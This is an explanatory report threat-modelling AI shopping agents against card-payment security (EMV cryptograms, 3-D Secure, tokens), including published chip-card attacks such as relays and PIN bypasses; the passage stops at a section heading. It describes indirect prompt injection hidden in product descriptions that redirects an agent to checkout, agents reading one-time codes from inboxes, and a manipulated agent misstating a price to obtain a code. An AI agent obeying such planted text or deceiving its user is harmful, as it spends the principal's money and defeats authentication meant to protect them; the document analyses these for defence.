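# Threat modelling agentic payments: which assumptions of EMV, 3-D Secure and PCI DSS fail when an AI agent makes the purchase

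## How a card payment works and what an AI agent changes

An agentic payment is a purchase in which an AI agent, software driven by a language model, carries out steps that a customer used to do by hand. The agent may search for the product, fill the basket, enter the delivery address and pay. When it pays by card, the payment runs over the same system of banks and card networks as any other card purchase. Companies built that system and its security standards for a customer at a till or keyboard. Some of the protections depend on the customer being there, while others work just as well when software does the buying.

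### One purchase, from checkout to chargeback

Suppose a customer buys hiking boots for $140 from an online shop. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025), a British study of Visa and Mastercard, lists five parties to such a sale. The customer holds the card and the merchant sells the boots. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that takes card payments for the merchant. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects issuers with acquirers and sets the rules between them. The industry calls this the "four-party" model because it doesn't count the network. The network typically has contracts only with the issuer and the acquirer, so its rules apply to the customer only through the issuer and to the merchant only through the acquirer.

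At the checkout, the customer types the card number, expiry date and usually the three-digit code from the back of the card. A payment gateway, the service that links the shop's website to the banks, encrypts these details and forwards them to the acquirer. According to Lloyds Bank's *How online payments work*, the acquirer then asks the issuer for the funds, the issuer approves or refuses, and the answer goes back through the gateway to the shop.

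This exchange is the authorisation. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper drawn from a briefing by Mastercard officials, describes checks that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has enough buying power for the amount. Fraud controls also run at several points along the route. Mastercard put its network's average response time at 130 milliseconds in 2012. These checks cover the card, the account and the pattern of spending, but they don't establish that the customer wanted these particular boots. In an ordinary purchase they don't need to, because the customer has just chosen the boots and pressed the button.

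No money has moved yet. The merchant's system stores a record of the approved sale and sends it to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day. The acquirer passes the records to the network for clearing. The network sorts them by issuer, sends each issuer the details it needs to bill its customers, and works out what each bank owes or is due. Settlement then moves the money between the banks. Approval at the checkout largely commits the issuer to paying, because under Mastercard's rules, as Herbst-Murphy reports them, an issuer must honour a valid sale that the merchant and acquirer submitted on time.

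The payment can still be reversed. If the boots never arrive, or the customer does not recognise the charge, the customer can complain to the issuer. Visa's June 2024 dispute guidelines for merchants describe the process. The issuer asks for an explanation and decides whether the network's rules allow a dispute. If they do, it sends the transaction back to the acquirer, which investigates and, if the claim is valid, takes the money out of the merchant's account. This reversal is called a chargeback. The merchant may contest it with documents, such as proof of delivery. A merchant that cannot remedy the dispute loses the $140 and often the boots as well. If the merchant's account is empty, the acquirer has to pay.

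### EMV is a family of specifications

EMV covers more than the chip on a card, although discussions of agents and card security often use the name for the chip alone. According to EMVCo's *Why EMV?*, the letters stand for Europay, Mastercard and Visa, the three companies behind a 1996 chip specification that aimed to cut fraud in shops. Mastercard and Visa set up EMVCo in 1999 to manage the specification. As chips made shops safer, fraud moved to purchases where nobody presents a card, and EMVCo extended its work to cover them. In 2014 it began working on payment tokens, which replace the card number. In 2016 it published its 3-D Secure specification, which lets an issuer authenticate the customer during an online purchase. EMVCo's *EMV Technologies* now lists both alongside contact and contactless chips, QR codes and Secure Remote Commerce, a standard for simpler online checkout.

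The chip standard therefore has no part in the boot purchase. A chip cannot protect an order placed by an online agent, just as it did not protect a typed card number before agents existed. The specifications that matter for online agents are 3-D Secure and payment tokens. EMVCo evidently agrees. When EMVCo (2025) announced its work on agentic payments, it named 3-D Secure, tokenisation and Secure Remote Commerce as the specifications it might extend, and left out the chip. PCI DSS comes from a separate body, the PCI Security Standards Council, and governs how companies look after card data.

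### Threat models, principals and operators

A threat model lists what must be protected, who might attack it, what they can do and where. For the boot purchase, the things to protect include the customer's money, the card number and the merchant's stock. The attackers include a thief with a stolen card number, a dishonest shop, and a customer who receives the boots then denies ordering them. They can act at the checkout page, in the merchant's database, or at the customer's phone or computer.

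Threat modelling is often most useful for identifying the threats that a system's designers left out. Designers build each protection against an attacker with particular powers. For example, a one-time code sent to the customer's phone stops a thief who has the card number but not the phone, but it does little against a thief who has both. A change in the way people buy things can give attackers a power that the designers assumed they lacked, even if the cryptography remains unbroken.

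When an AI agent makes a purchase, the principal and the operator are no longer the same. The principal is the person or firm whose money pays for the purchase and whose wishes it should follow. The operator is the person or software that carries out the steps. When the customer buys the boots by hand, one person fills both roles, so a check on the operator is also a check on the principal. If the person at the keyboard is the cardholder, the bank can reasonably assume that the cardholder wants the boots.

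People have separated the two roles before. An office assistant books flights on the company's card. A phone company charges its customers' cards every month under a permission they gave once, which makes the merchant the operator. But the assistant has an employment contract, the phone company has an agreement with an acquirer, and both can usually distinguish instructions given by the person they act for from text on a web page. A shopping agent is weaker on both counts, because the company that runs it, the agent provider, is not one of the regulator's five parties, and the agent's model works from whatever text it receives.

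### The same purchase through a shopping agent

Now the customer asks an agent to find hiking boots in their size for under $150 and buy them. The agent can do this in different ways, and what it exposes depends on which one it uses.

An AI agent may make the purchase through a web browser. Its software loads a page and sends the text, or a picture of the page, to a language model. The model returns an action, such as clicking a link or typing into a field, and the software performs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the order confirmation appears. The card details may be stored in the browser, in the customer's account with the merchant, or with the agent itself. To the merchant, this can look like an ordinary visit, and the authorisation request that reaches the issuer may be the same as if the customer had made the purchase by hand. The model receives everything on the pages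 opened on the way to the checkout, including product descriptions, reviews and advertisements.

The agent may instead call a checkout interface that the merchant provides for software. It sends a structured message with the item, quantity, address and means of payment, and the merchant's system replies with a total and then a confirmation. OpenAI has promoted the Agentic Commerce Protocol as a common format for these messages, and Google has promoted the Universal Commerce Protocol. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) describes the launch of an early example, Instant Checkout. ChatGPT suggested products, and the user clicked a "Buy" button and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details in the chat. With this kind of interface, the merchant can know that the order came through an agent's platform. The model has no checkout page to misread, but it still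 chooses among products that sellers have described in their own words.

Most agent orders so far use the browser route, in which the agent operates the merchant's existing web pages. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that screens orders for fraud, found that 20% of agent orders on its network went through a commerce protocol in the week of 23 November 2026. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, accordingly put the browser share at over 80%.

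With either route, the customer may be somewhere else when the purchase happens. An agent told to buy the boots if the price drops below $120 this month may complete the order at three in the morning. Payment specialists call this a human-not-present purchase. In a human-present purchase, the customer approves the final basket. When introducing its draft framework for agentic payments, EMVCo gives the example of a consumer who sets limits and is absent when the payment goes through. It accepts that the assumptions behind traditional commerce "do not necessarily apply". It also singles out cases that extend over time, such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. A merchant that receives a $140 order under a $300 monthly budget, for example, cannot tell how much the agent has already spent elsewhere.

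In September 2026 Mastercard introduced a virtual card that a person can give to an AI agent, which can then buy things without asking before each purchase. The cardholder can cap the spending, restrict the agent to certain retailers, or require approval before checkout (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). The first two settings limit how much can go wrong, but an agent with a $150 cap can still spend $149 on the wrong boots. Only the approval setting lets a person review the order before checkout, and it helps only if the screen shows the true order and the person reads it.

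### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the aims of the text's author. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text directly to the model, as when a visitor to a shop's sales chatbot writes a message intended to get a discount the shop never offered. The person typing to a shopping agent is normally the principal, who has little reason to attack their own purchase, so direct injection is mostly a risk when a stranger has gained access to the account.

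Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in content that the model will fetch, is the larger problem for a shopping agent. A seller of poor boots might add a line to the product description, perhaps in white letters on a white background, stating that the user has already chosen this pair and that the assistant should go straight to checkout. The customer doesn't see the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the customer's request and the agent provider's instructions. Developers can label web content as untrusted and train the model to disregard orders in it, which makes attacks fail more often. But the model still has to read the description to do its job, and it relies on learned behaviour, not a fixed rule, to separate information from instructions.

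In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy described the standard case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the system's billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to write some output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing file, even though nobody had stolen a password and each permission worked as designed.

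A shopping agent with a payment card is a deputy of this kind. The seller of the poor boots cannot charge the customer's card at will, but the agent can spend on it, so the seller only has to redirect the agent. In ordinary card theft, a thief uses a stolen number on an unfamiliar device or with an odd delivery address, and fraud controls check for such mismatches. When a seller redirects an agent, the card is genuine, the account is in good standing, the boots go to the customer's home, and the customer did tell the agent to buy boots. The purchase can therefore pass every authorisation test that Herbst-Murphy lists.

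If the agent misreads a size chart and orders boots two sizes too small, the records at the bank and the shop may look the same as those of an attack or of a purchase the customer wanted. Several of the new safeguards, especially signed mandates, are meant to help tell these cases apart by recording what the customer authorised.

### How far agent checkout had spread by late 2026

According to the available figures, agents placed well under 1% of online orders in late 2026, but the number was rising very fast. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders during Cyber Week, up to 30 November, as in the 2025 peak season, mostly because there were so few in 2025. Huxiu put agents' share at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of transaction value. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put it at about one Black Friday order in 6,150, roughly 25 times lower than Huxiu's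 share of transactions.

These numbers seem inconsistent. Forter's average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. If agents place 0.4% of orders and each is worth about twice the usual amount, their share of the value should be closer to 0.9% than 0.2%. The two shares probably come from different sets of merchants or use different definitions of an agent's order. They show that agent checkout was rare, but not much else.

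A much larger figure comes from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which reported that AI traffic to American retail sites had grown by 91% in a year and that these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than others. Adobe counted people who clicked a link in an AI service and arrived at a shop. This is good evidence that shoppers take advice from AI, but it does not show how often they let AI pay.

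Purchases with nobody present were probably even rarer. Meta's agent Muse placed 47% of the agent orders on Forter's network over the 90 days that Huxiu covered, and Sataua noted that Muse asks the user for final approval of each purchase. So a person seems to have approved about half of these orders.

Merchants have also been slow to adopt AI shopping tools. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates OpenAI's removal of Instant Checkout to 4 March 2026, less than six months after its launch. The day before, Shopify's president had told investors that only about a dozen of the platform's merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported that Amazon was still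 blocking outside agents in October.

Consumers' reluctance to let AI pay for them depends heavily on what they are asked. Visa (2026) commissioned a survey of 2,065 American adults in May and found that 72% had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. The same survey found that 61% would trust Visa to handle such payments, though Visa has a commercial interest in that result. Fewer consumers would let an agent buy without their approval. Only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would allow it under conditions set in advance, according to research for the payments company ACI Worldwide cited by Sataua, and *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) put the figure at one consumer in ten. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) likewise found that most people in Europe were not ready to give an agent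 control of their money.

By contrast, a survey by the marketing agency Croud found that 69% of Americans were open to AI purchasing on their behalf, according to MediaPost's *Study* (2026). The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a person can be open to an agent that fills in the forms and still want to confirm the purchase themselves. Muse works roughly this way.

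## What EMV chip cards prove

The chip plays no part in online purchases, but the payment tokens that agents use rely on the same basic mechanism, a code computed from the payment details with a secret key. Researchers have spent years working out what the chip's version of that code does and doesn't prove.

### From inserted card to cryptogram

A chip payment has three stages: the terminal authenticates the card, the cardholder is verified, and the card and the issuer authorise the transaction. *The EMV Standard* (Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo, 2020) reconstructs the full exchange from more than 2,000 pages of specification and over 30 logs of real transactions.

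In the first stage the terminal reads the card number, the expiry date and, if the card supports them, certificates that link the card to its issuer. In static authentication, the oldest method, the terminal checks the issuer's signature on this fixed data. This check detects any change to the data, but a counterfeiter can copy the data and signature together. In dynamic authentication the terminal sends a random number and the card signs it with a private key stored in the chip. A counterfeit card made from the fixed data lacks this key, so it can't produce a valid signature. In combined authentication the card also signs the transaction details, including the amount.

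In the second stage, the customer usually enters a PIN. With an offline PIN, the terminal passes the digits to the card, which compares them with a stored value and returns a success or failure code. With an online PIN, the terminal encrypts the digits and sends them to the issuer. A phone used for contactless payment checks the customer's fingerprint or face itself and signals to the terminal that it has done so. Some payments need only a paper signature, or no check at all.

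For the third stage, the terminal sends the card the details of the sale, typically the amount, currency, date, country and a 32-bit random number. The card adds a counter that goes up by one with every transaction. From these it computes the cryptogram:

session key = f(master key, counter)

cryptogram = MAC(session key; amount, currency, date, random number, counter, other details)

Here f is a function that derives one key from another, and MAC is a message authentication code, a short code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. Only the card and the issuer hold the master key. The terminal forwards the details and the cryptogram through the acquirer and the network, and the issuer repeats the calculation on the details it received. If the result matches the cryptogram, the card processed those same details.

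The counter lets the issuer reject a cryptogram it has seen before. The random number is supposed to show that the card computed the cryptogram during this sale and not earlier. After checking the account, the issuer returns its decision with a second cryptogram, so the card can confirm that the issuer sent it. The card then generates a final cryptogram, which the merchant keeps in case of a dispute.

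The terminal can't check these cryptograms because it lacks the key. So if it approves a small payment offline, the issuer may discover a false cryptogram only after the buyer has left with the goods.

### Counterfeiters, thieves and an honest terminal

The chip was a response to gangs that copied magnetic stripes. A stripe holds fixed data, so a copy works as well as the original, but a copied chip card can't produce a valid cryptogram without the key. The PIN was meant to stop thieves who had the real card. Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues judge the system by these two goals in *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), and both goals are about stopping someone other than the cardholder from paying.

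Merchants don't get the card's master key, because they could use it to forge payments. But EMV still relies on the merchant's terminal to display the right amount, generate the random number, and report correctly how it verified the customer. It also relies on the customer to look at the display before entering the PIN. Each of the main attacks on the protocol exploits one of these dependencies.

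### A $20 lunch and a $2,000 cryptogram

*Keep your enemies close* (Drimer and Murdoch, 2007) describes a customer, Alice, who pays for lunch at a restaurant with a dishonest waiter. The terminal shows $20. Alice inserts her card and types her PIN, but the waiter has replaced the terminal's electronics, and her card receives a request for $2,000.

Suppose the card's counter is at 41. The card derives a session key from 41 and uses it to compute a cryptogram over $2,000, the date, the random number and the counter. The issuer repeats the calculation with the values it receives and gets the same cryptogram. If someone had changed $2,000 to $3,000 between the card and the issuer, the cryptograms would have differed and the issuer would have declined the payment. But the $20 appeared only on the terminal's screen and was never an input to the calculation. The card has no screen that could have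 shown Alice the $2,000.

The cryptogram therefore binds what the terminal sent to the card. It doesn't bind what the customer saw, let alone what she wanted.

In Drimer and Murdoch's version, the $2,000 request comes from an honest jeweller across town, so the restaurant's name doesn't appear on Alice's bank statement as it would if the waiter had overcharged her. The waiter's accomplice inserts a fake card into the jeweller's terminal, and a pair of laptops relays every message between that terminal and Alice's card. The accomplice hears Alice's PIN through a headset and types it in. Alice is charged for a diamond ring instead of her lunch.

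Drimer and Murdoch built the relay from ordinary electronics and a second-hand terminal from eBay. They used it to complete a payment on a live British terminal, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder. In a bench test with a bank's handheld card reader, the relay still worked after they added three seconds of delay, in principle enough time for a signal to reach an attacker 450,000 km away and return. The UK payments association at the time knew of no criminal use of the attack, and Drimer and Murdoch thought this was because thieves had easier methods.

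They preferred a defence called distance bounding. The terminal sends the card a rapid series of random single bits, and the card must answer each one immediately with a bit derived from a secret key. The round-trip time sets an upper limit on how far away the card can be. Grotta (2016) reported in *Mastercard Armours Its Contactless Cards Against Relay Attacks* that Mastercard had changed its specifications to resist contactless relays. EMVCo also included relay protection in the contactless terminal software it specified in 2022, and later opened approval testing for that software (EMVCo, 2024). In May 2026, EMVCo circulated draft relay-resistance requirements for another version of the terminal software.

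Distance bounding would protect Alice from the jeweller's charge, but it wouldn't stop a terminal in front of her from showing $20 and requesting $2,000. To catch that, she needs a display she can trust. Drimer and Murdoch discuss an "electronic attorney", a small device that the customer owns and places between the card and the terminal. It shows the amount the terminal has requested and lets the payment continue only if the customer presses a button. They also mention cards with built-in displays and payment by phone. They set the extra device aside mainly because of its cost, its complexity and likely resistance from banks, and they note that malware could compromise a phone.

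### Paying without the PIN

In 2010, Murdoch and colleagues demonstrated an attack that lets a thief use a stolen card without knowing its PIN. The thief puts a small circuit between the card and the terminal. When the terminal sends the PIN to the card for checking, the circuit blocks the message and returns the success code, so the terminal accepts any four digits. The card receives no PIN and proceeds as if the terminal had chosen a signature instead.

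The issuer should have been able to spot the discrepancy, but neither it nor the terminal had all the evidence. The cryptogram covers a status field from the terminal, but for cardholder verification that field recorded only failures, so it looked the same whether a PIN check had succeeded or had never taken place. Another field recorded whether the card had checked a PIN. The terminal couldn't decode that field. The issuer could, but it didn't reliably know which verification method the terminal had used.

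The equipment was about $200 of electronics and a laptop. It worked with several cards on live terminals at three sites, and a receipt for a payment made with the wrong PIN read "Verified by PIN". According to Basin and colleagues, criminals in France and Belgium are believed to have used the same method to take around €600,000 in 2010 and 2011.

The most direct fix is for the card to include the terminal's record of the verification method in the cryptogram's inputs, so that the card and issuer can compare it with what happened. EMVCo is also retiring the form of offline PIN that sends the digits to the card unencrypted. It planned to start with unattended terminals, and it revised its bulletin on the change in May 2026. This change makes the PIN harder to intercept but doesn't stop this attack. Basin and colleagues found the same mismatch between card and terminal when the offline PIN was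 encrypted, because the card's response was still not authenticated.

### Cryptograms recorded in advance

In 2011 HSBC refused to refund a Maltese customer for a series of cash withdrawals in Majorca. The bank's logs showed that the cash machine's "unpredictable number" was mostly a counter that restarted every three minutes. *Chip and Skim* (Bond, Choudary and colleagues, 2012) describes how a criminal could exploit this in a "pre-play attack". A tampered shop terminal records the customer's PIN and, while the customer waits for a payment to go through, collects dozens of extra cryptograms from the card, based on numbers that the cash machine will generate later. The criminal loads these cryptograms onto a fake card and inserts it in the cash machine when one of those numbers comes up.

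The criminal must choose the country, date and amount in advance, and if the issuer rejects out-of-order counters, the attack stops working once the customer uses the real card again. The criminal doesn't need to choose a particular machine, because the standard Visa format examined in the paper required the terminal's country code as an input to the cryptogram, but not the terminal's identity.

Bond and colleagues collected numbers from 22 cash machines and five shop terminals. Eleven of the cash machines showed a pattern that reduced the randomness from 32 bits to 27. This was a sign of poor design, but it still left over 100 million possible values, and the researchers couldn't use the pattern to predict the numbers. The machines that used simple counters were a more serious problem. EMV's conformance test may have encouraged the use of counters, since it required only that four consecutive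 numbers be different, which is always true of a counter. In a laboratory test with cards whose keys the researchers knew, a fake card loaded with recorded cryptograms gave the same responses as a real one.

Better random numbers fix only part of the problem. The 2014 version of *Chip and Skim* describes an attack that works even when the terminal's number is perfectly random. The attacker records a cryptogram for a number they chose, presents it at a terminal, and then replaces the terminal's number with the chosen one in the message to the bank. Malware on the terminal or a device on the network could make the replacement. The issuer depends on the number being fresh, but the merchant's side generates it and the issuer cannot independently check it. Bond and colleagues had seen one likely case, in which a customer reported making one small purchase but the bank's records showed six large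 ones.

EMVCo has since specified a method for generating the terminal's unpredictable number, in a bulletin quoted on the GitHub page *EMV-co approved Terminal Unpredictable Number algorithm*. The method addresses predictable numbers but doesn't stop someone from replacing a good number in transit.

### What a formal proof covers

Researchers had been finding attacks on EMV one at a time for a decade when Basin and colleagues tried to examine the whole design. They wrote a mathematical model of EMV for Tamarin, a program that searches for a sequence of messages that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. The attacker in the model can read, block and change everything that passes between card and terminal. Basin and colleagues tested whether the issuer would honour every payment a terminal accepted, and whether the parties to an accepted payment agreed on its details, including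 how the cardholder was verified.

Of 24 configurations for inserted cards, only three had all the properties, and all three used combined authentication. Only one of the three, which used an online PIN, also checked that the payer was the cardholder without relying on a cashier.

In their analysis of the 16 contactless configurations, Basin and colleagues found a new PIN bypass for Visa cards. The card sends the terminal a field that specifies which check to perform, and in the common configuration neither the cryptogram nor a signature protected it. An attacker could change two bits to make the terminal skip the PIN and record that a phone had already verified its owner. The researchers built a phone app to do this and used it, with their own cards, to pay about $190 in a staffed shop. Mastercard's cryptogram covered the equivalent field, so the same change would have led to a declined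 payment.

They proposed that terminals request and check the card's signature on Visa contactless payments, and send every payment to the issuer for approval. They proved that the repaired protocol had the required properties, and terminals could adopt it through a software update. None of the more than ten live terminals they tested was using the secure configuration at the time.

This is strong evidence about the protocol, but the proof depends on its assumptions. The model assumes that random numbers are unpredictable and that the link between terminal and bank is secure, which excludes both forms of the pre-play attack. Its parties are the card, the terminal and the bank, but not the customer. A relay that passes messages on unchanged leaves those three in complete agreement, so Alice's payment for the diamond ring would satisfy every property even in the best configuration.

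### The same guarantees with an agent

Some payment tokens produce cryptograms in the same way as chip cards, and a shopping agent could pay with one. A valid cryptogram would still prove that something with access to the key took part. With a plastic card, that access normally required someone to hold the card. An agent can have access at any hour for as long as its permissions last, so a valid cryptogram is much weaker evidence that the cardholder is involved.

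The freshness guarantee also holds when an agent pays, provided that the party relying on the random number generates it or can verify its source. The counter prevents a merchant from using one cryptogram twice, but an agent that repeats an order can still obtain two valid cryptograms.

The cryptogram protects the integrity of the transaction data only from the moment the key is used. If a hidden line in a product description leads the agent to buy the poor boots for $140, the cryptogram will correctly cover $140. The chip's standard inputs don't include the product. A designer could add the merchant and the basket, which would stop anyone from swapping the boots after the agent had chosen them, but the agent's bad choice would still get a valid cryptogram.

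The assumption of physical presence fails most completely. In a shop, a purchase made in one place with a key held in another indicates a relay attack. Online agents normally buy this way, so distance bounding is not useful for them.

The other failure is that a person may never read the amount. Alice looked at a screen, although it was the wrong one. A shopping agent takes the total from a page or message supplied by the merchant, which may contain a prompt injection. The nearest equivalent of the electronic attorney is a trusted surface, a screen or program not run by a language model that shows the principal what is about to be signed. Newer agent protocols provide for one, but in a human-not-present purchase it can show the principal only the limits, not the final order.

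## What 3-D Secure confirms

An online shop has no card terminal, so the issuer needs another way to check who is paying. The card industry's main answer is 3-D Secure (3DS). According to EMVCo's *EMV 3DS for E-commerce* (2022), merchants use it to confirm that the person making the purchase is the cardholder. *Tokenization and 3-D Secure* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Glenbrook Partners, argues that payment tokens will not make 3DS unnecessary, because a token protects the card number while 3DS authenticates the payer.

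The EU and the UK require strong authentication for most online payments, and card issuers there usually rely on 3DS to provide it. In many other markets merchants can choose whether to use 3DS, so an agent may buy from a shop that runs none of these checks.

### From the merchant's request to the result code

Suppose the customer buys the $140 boots without using an agent. Before requesting authorisation, the merchant sends an authentication request, which involves three servers, according to the payment-security company Evervault. The merchant's 3DS server starts the request, the card network's directory server routes it, and the issuer's access control server determines the response.

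The request describes the purchase, the cardholder and the device. For a purchase in a browser, EMVCo's 3-D Secure white paper lists fields that include the IP address, the language, the time zone, the screen's size and colour depth, and the browser's type and version. The merchant can add the billing and delivery addresses, the email address, phone numbers, and what it knows about the customer's account. The issuer can also collect data itself by having the merchant's page load a hidden frame, where a script records further characteristics of the browser, typically within five seconds. In a merchant's phone app, a built-in component collects the device data and encrypts them so that the merchant can't read or change them.

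The issuer uses all this to estimate the risk. A familiar laptop and the usual delivery address suggest that the buyer is the cardholder, while a new device in another country suggests a thief. If the risk is low, the issuer authenticates the purchase without involving the customer, which is called the frictionless path. If the risk is high, the issuer sends the customer a challenge. Odom's *Optimising online payment authentication with EMV 3-D Secure* gives two common kinds: entering a one-time code sent to the customer's phone, and approving the payment in the bank's app. Issuers can also use passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that the customer usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

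The issuer then returns a result code. If authentication succeeded, the merchant also gets a cryptographic value to include in its authorisation request. The code affects who pays for fraud. The payment processor IXOPAY lists Mastercard's codes in its *Brand Specific Guidelines*. After a successful authentication, coded "Y", the issuer is liable. After an "information only" request, coded "I", liability stays on the acquirer's side, usually with the merchant. A merchant that asks to skip authentication under an exemption may therefore spare its customer some trouble but remain liable for fraud.

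When a thief pays with a stolen card number, the merchant will probably bear the loss if it hasn't used 3DS, but the issuer normally bears it if the thief passes 3DS. This transfer is called the liability shift. According to Moneris' *3-D Secure Authentication*, an acquirer's guide, it applies only to certain fraud-related chargebacks, so a merchant that never delivers the goods can still lose the money.

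### From passwords to dynamic linking

The original 3DS was much cruder. As fraud moved online, British fraud losses from purchases made without presenting a card rose by 118% between 2003 and 2008, to £328.4 million. Banks responded by adding a password form to checkout. Murdoch and Anderson wrote in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010) that 3DS "might be a textbook example of how not to design an authentication protocol".

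The 3DS password form appeared in a frame or pop-up with no address bar, so customers couldn't easily check who was asking for their password. When one researcher traced the form's web address and called his bank, the bank told him it was a phishing site. The site belonged to the contractor that ran 3DS for many British banks. Some banks let anyone who knew the cardholder's date of birth reset the password. Merchants who used the system had less liability for disputed payments, while banks wrote terms that passed the losses on to customers.

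Murdoch and Anderson thought that 3-D Secure should have asked the customer to approve a particular payment, instead of confirming that the customer controlled a card number. They suggested a prompt such as "You're about to pay $X to merchant Y", followed by a request for a code. In the long run, they suggested a payment device with a trustworthy display.

EU law later adopted much of the first idea. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* defines strong customer authentication as a check on at least two of three kinds of element: something the customer knows, something they possess, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, it also requires dynamic linking, which means that the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code.

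For example, if a customer approves a payment of €130 to a boot shop, the resulting code is valid only for one payment of that amount to that shop. If the shop then tries to take €230, or a criminal diverts the payment to someone else, the issuer must refuse. The European Banking Authority has clarified that the code need not be computed on the payer's device. A six-digit code sent by text message may therefore contain no information about the purchase and be linked to the shop and the €130 only in the issuer's records.

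Dynamic linking is stricter than the chip's cryptogram because it requires the payer to be aware of the true amount. The cryptogram was valid whatever amount Alice had seen.

### Whose device the data describe

Some of EMVCo's definitions refer to the cardholder, such as screen height, which is the height of "the Cardholder's screen". If an agent works inside the customer's browser, all of these values stay accurate, because the laptop, the IP address and the time zone are the customer's. The issuer will therefore probably see little risk, even though the data no longer help to show who is operating the laptop.

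A hosted browser runs on the agent provider's servers, so its IP address would normally belong to a data centre, its time zone may be the server's, and its screen size may be only a software setting. An honest customer could therefore look unfamiliar to the issuer. Under the EU regulation, an issuer can't use the low-risk exemption if it detects unusual information about the payer's device or an abnormal location, so it may have to send a challenge. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that many fraud systems also raise an alert when payment requests arrive in quick succession, and an agent can legitimately make several within seconds.

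Issuers could learn to accept traffic from well-known agent providers, which would reduce false alarms. But a thief could enter a stolen card number into an account with the same provider, and the thief's orders would come from the same servers with the same browser settings. The device data would help identify the provider but not distinguish its customers from one another. 3DS also lets an issuer link a device to a card during a challenge, so that later purchases from that device look safer. If the device is a hosted browser, the issuer would be trusting a machine the customer doesn't control.

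When an agent orders through a checkout interface, there may be no customer browser to describe, unless the agent provider passes on data from the customer's phone. EMVCo warns that dummy data can lead to more challenges or a declined authentication, so the merchant can't safely invent the missing values. EMVCo is considering an indicator that would tell the issuer an agent was involved.

### A challenge at three in the morning

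When the agent finds the boots for under $120 at three in the morning, the issuer may consider the purchase low-risk. If so, the purchase goes through on the frictionless path while the customer sleeps. The merchant receives the same successful result as if the customer had been at the keyboard, although the issuer has only judged that the purchase looks normal.

If the issuer sends a challenge instead, nobody answers and the order fails. This failure is fairly safe, because the customer misses a bargain rather than losing $120. But it also gives the customer, the merchant and the agent provider a reason to avoid challenges.

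The EU regulation lets issuers skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30 if earlier exempt payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. An issuer that uses the five-payment limit could let an agent make five €30 purchases, €150 in all, without contacting the customer. An attacker who knew this could plant prompt injections that steer agents towards cheap items.

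3DS has a safer option for absent customers called decoupled authentication, in which the issuer contacts the customer separately from the checkout, for instance through the bank's app. Odom describes it as suitable for some telephone orders and subscription payments. The boot buyer could approve the purchase at breakfast if the shop would hold the order and the price until then. This would involve the customer again, so the purchase would no longer be fully unattended.

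### Codes the agent can read

A one-time code is meant to prove possession, because whoever types it in presumably has the phone that received it. But an agent can complete the challenge alone, without the phone, if the bank sends codes by email and the agent can read the inbox, or if the customer's text messages also appear on a computer the agent controls.

Some customers might welcome this because it would let the three o'clock order go through, but it also weakens the protection against attackers. The EU regulation requires the elements to be independent, so that a breach of one doesn't compromise the others. An agent that holds the customer's password and can read the inbox has both elements in one place. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies a standard to agent approvals in general under which a code would count as a second factor only if someone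 who has compromised the agent still can't produce it.

An attacker might not need to take over a real payment. A malicious page could imitate a bank's challenge and ask for the code, which the agent could fetch from the inbox and submit. The web address alone may not show whether the page is genuine, although an agent might check it more patiently than a hurried shopper would. A bank once mistook its own contractor's address for a phishing site.

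Fingerprint approval in the bank's app is much more secure because the agent can cause the request to appear on the customer's phone but can't supply the fingerprint. The protection is weaker if the app accepts a tap instead and the agent can operate the phone.

### Reading the merchant's name and the amount

Visa's design guidelines for approval in a bank's app require the checkout page to include the sentence "you must verify payment to [Merchant] for [Amount]". With a hosted browser, this sentence goes to the model. If the agent can also get the code, it can finish the purchase without any person seeing the merchant's name or the amount.

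The customer can be misled even when they supply the code themselves. Suppose a manipulated agent writes in its chat window that it has found the boots for $120 and needs the code from the customer's phone, when the real payment is $240 to a different shop. If the text message contains only the code, or the customer doesn't read the rest of it, they have no warning. The code is valid only for $240 to that shop, so the issuer's technical link between code and payment is intact. But dynamic linking also requires the customer to be aware of the true amount and payee, and here they aren't. The regulation also requires payment firms to protect the authenticity of the information they display to the payer, which they can't do in an agent provider's chat window.

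The bank's app avoids this problem because the issuer can send the merchant's name and the amount directly to the customer's phone, without the language model writing or relaying them. In this form, 3DS provides the trusted display that chip cards lacked, and a customer who reads it can catch an agent that is about to overpay or buy from an unknown shop.

### The wrong boots at the right price

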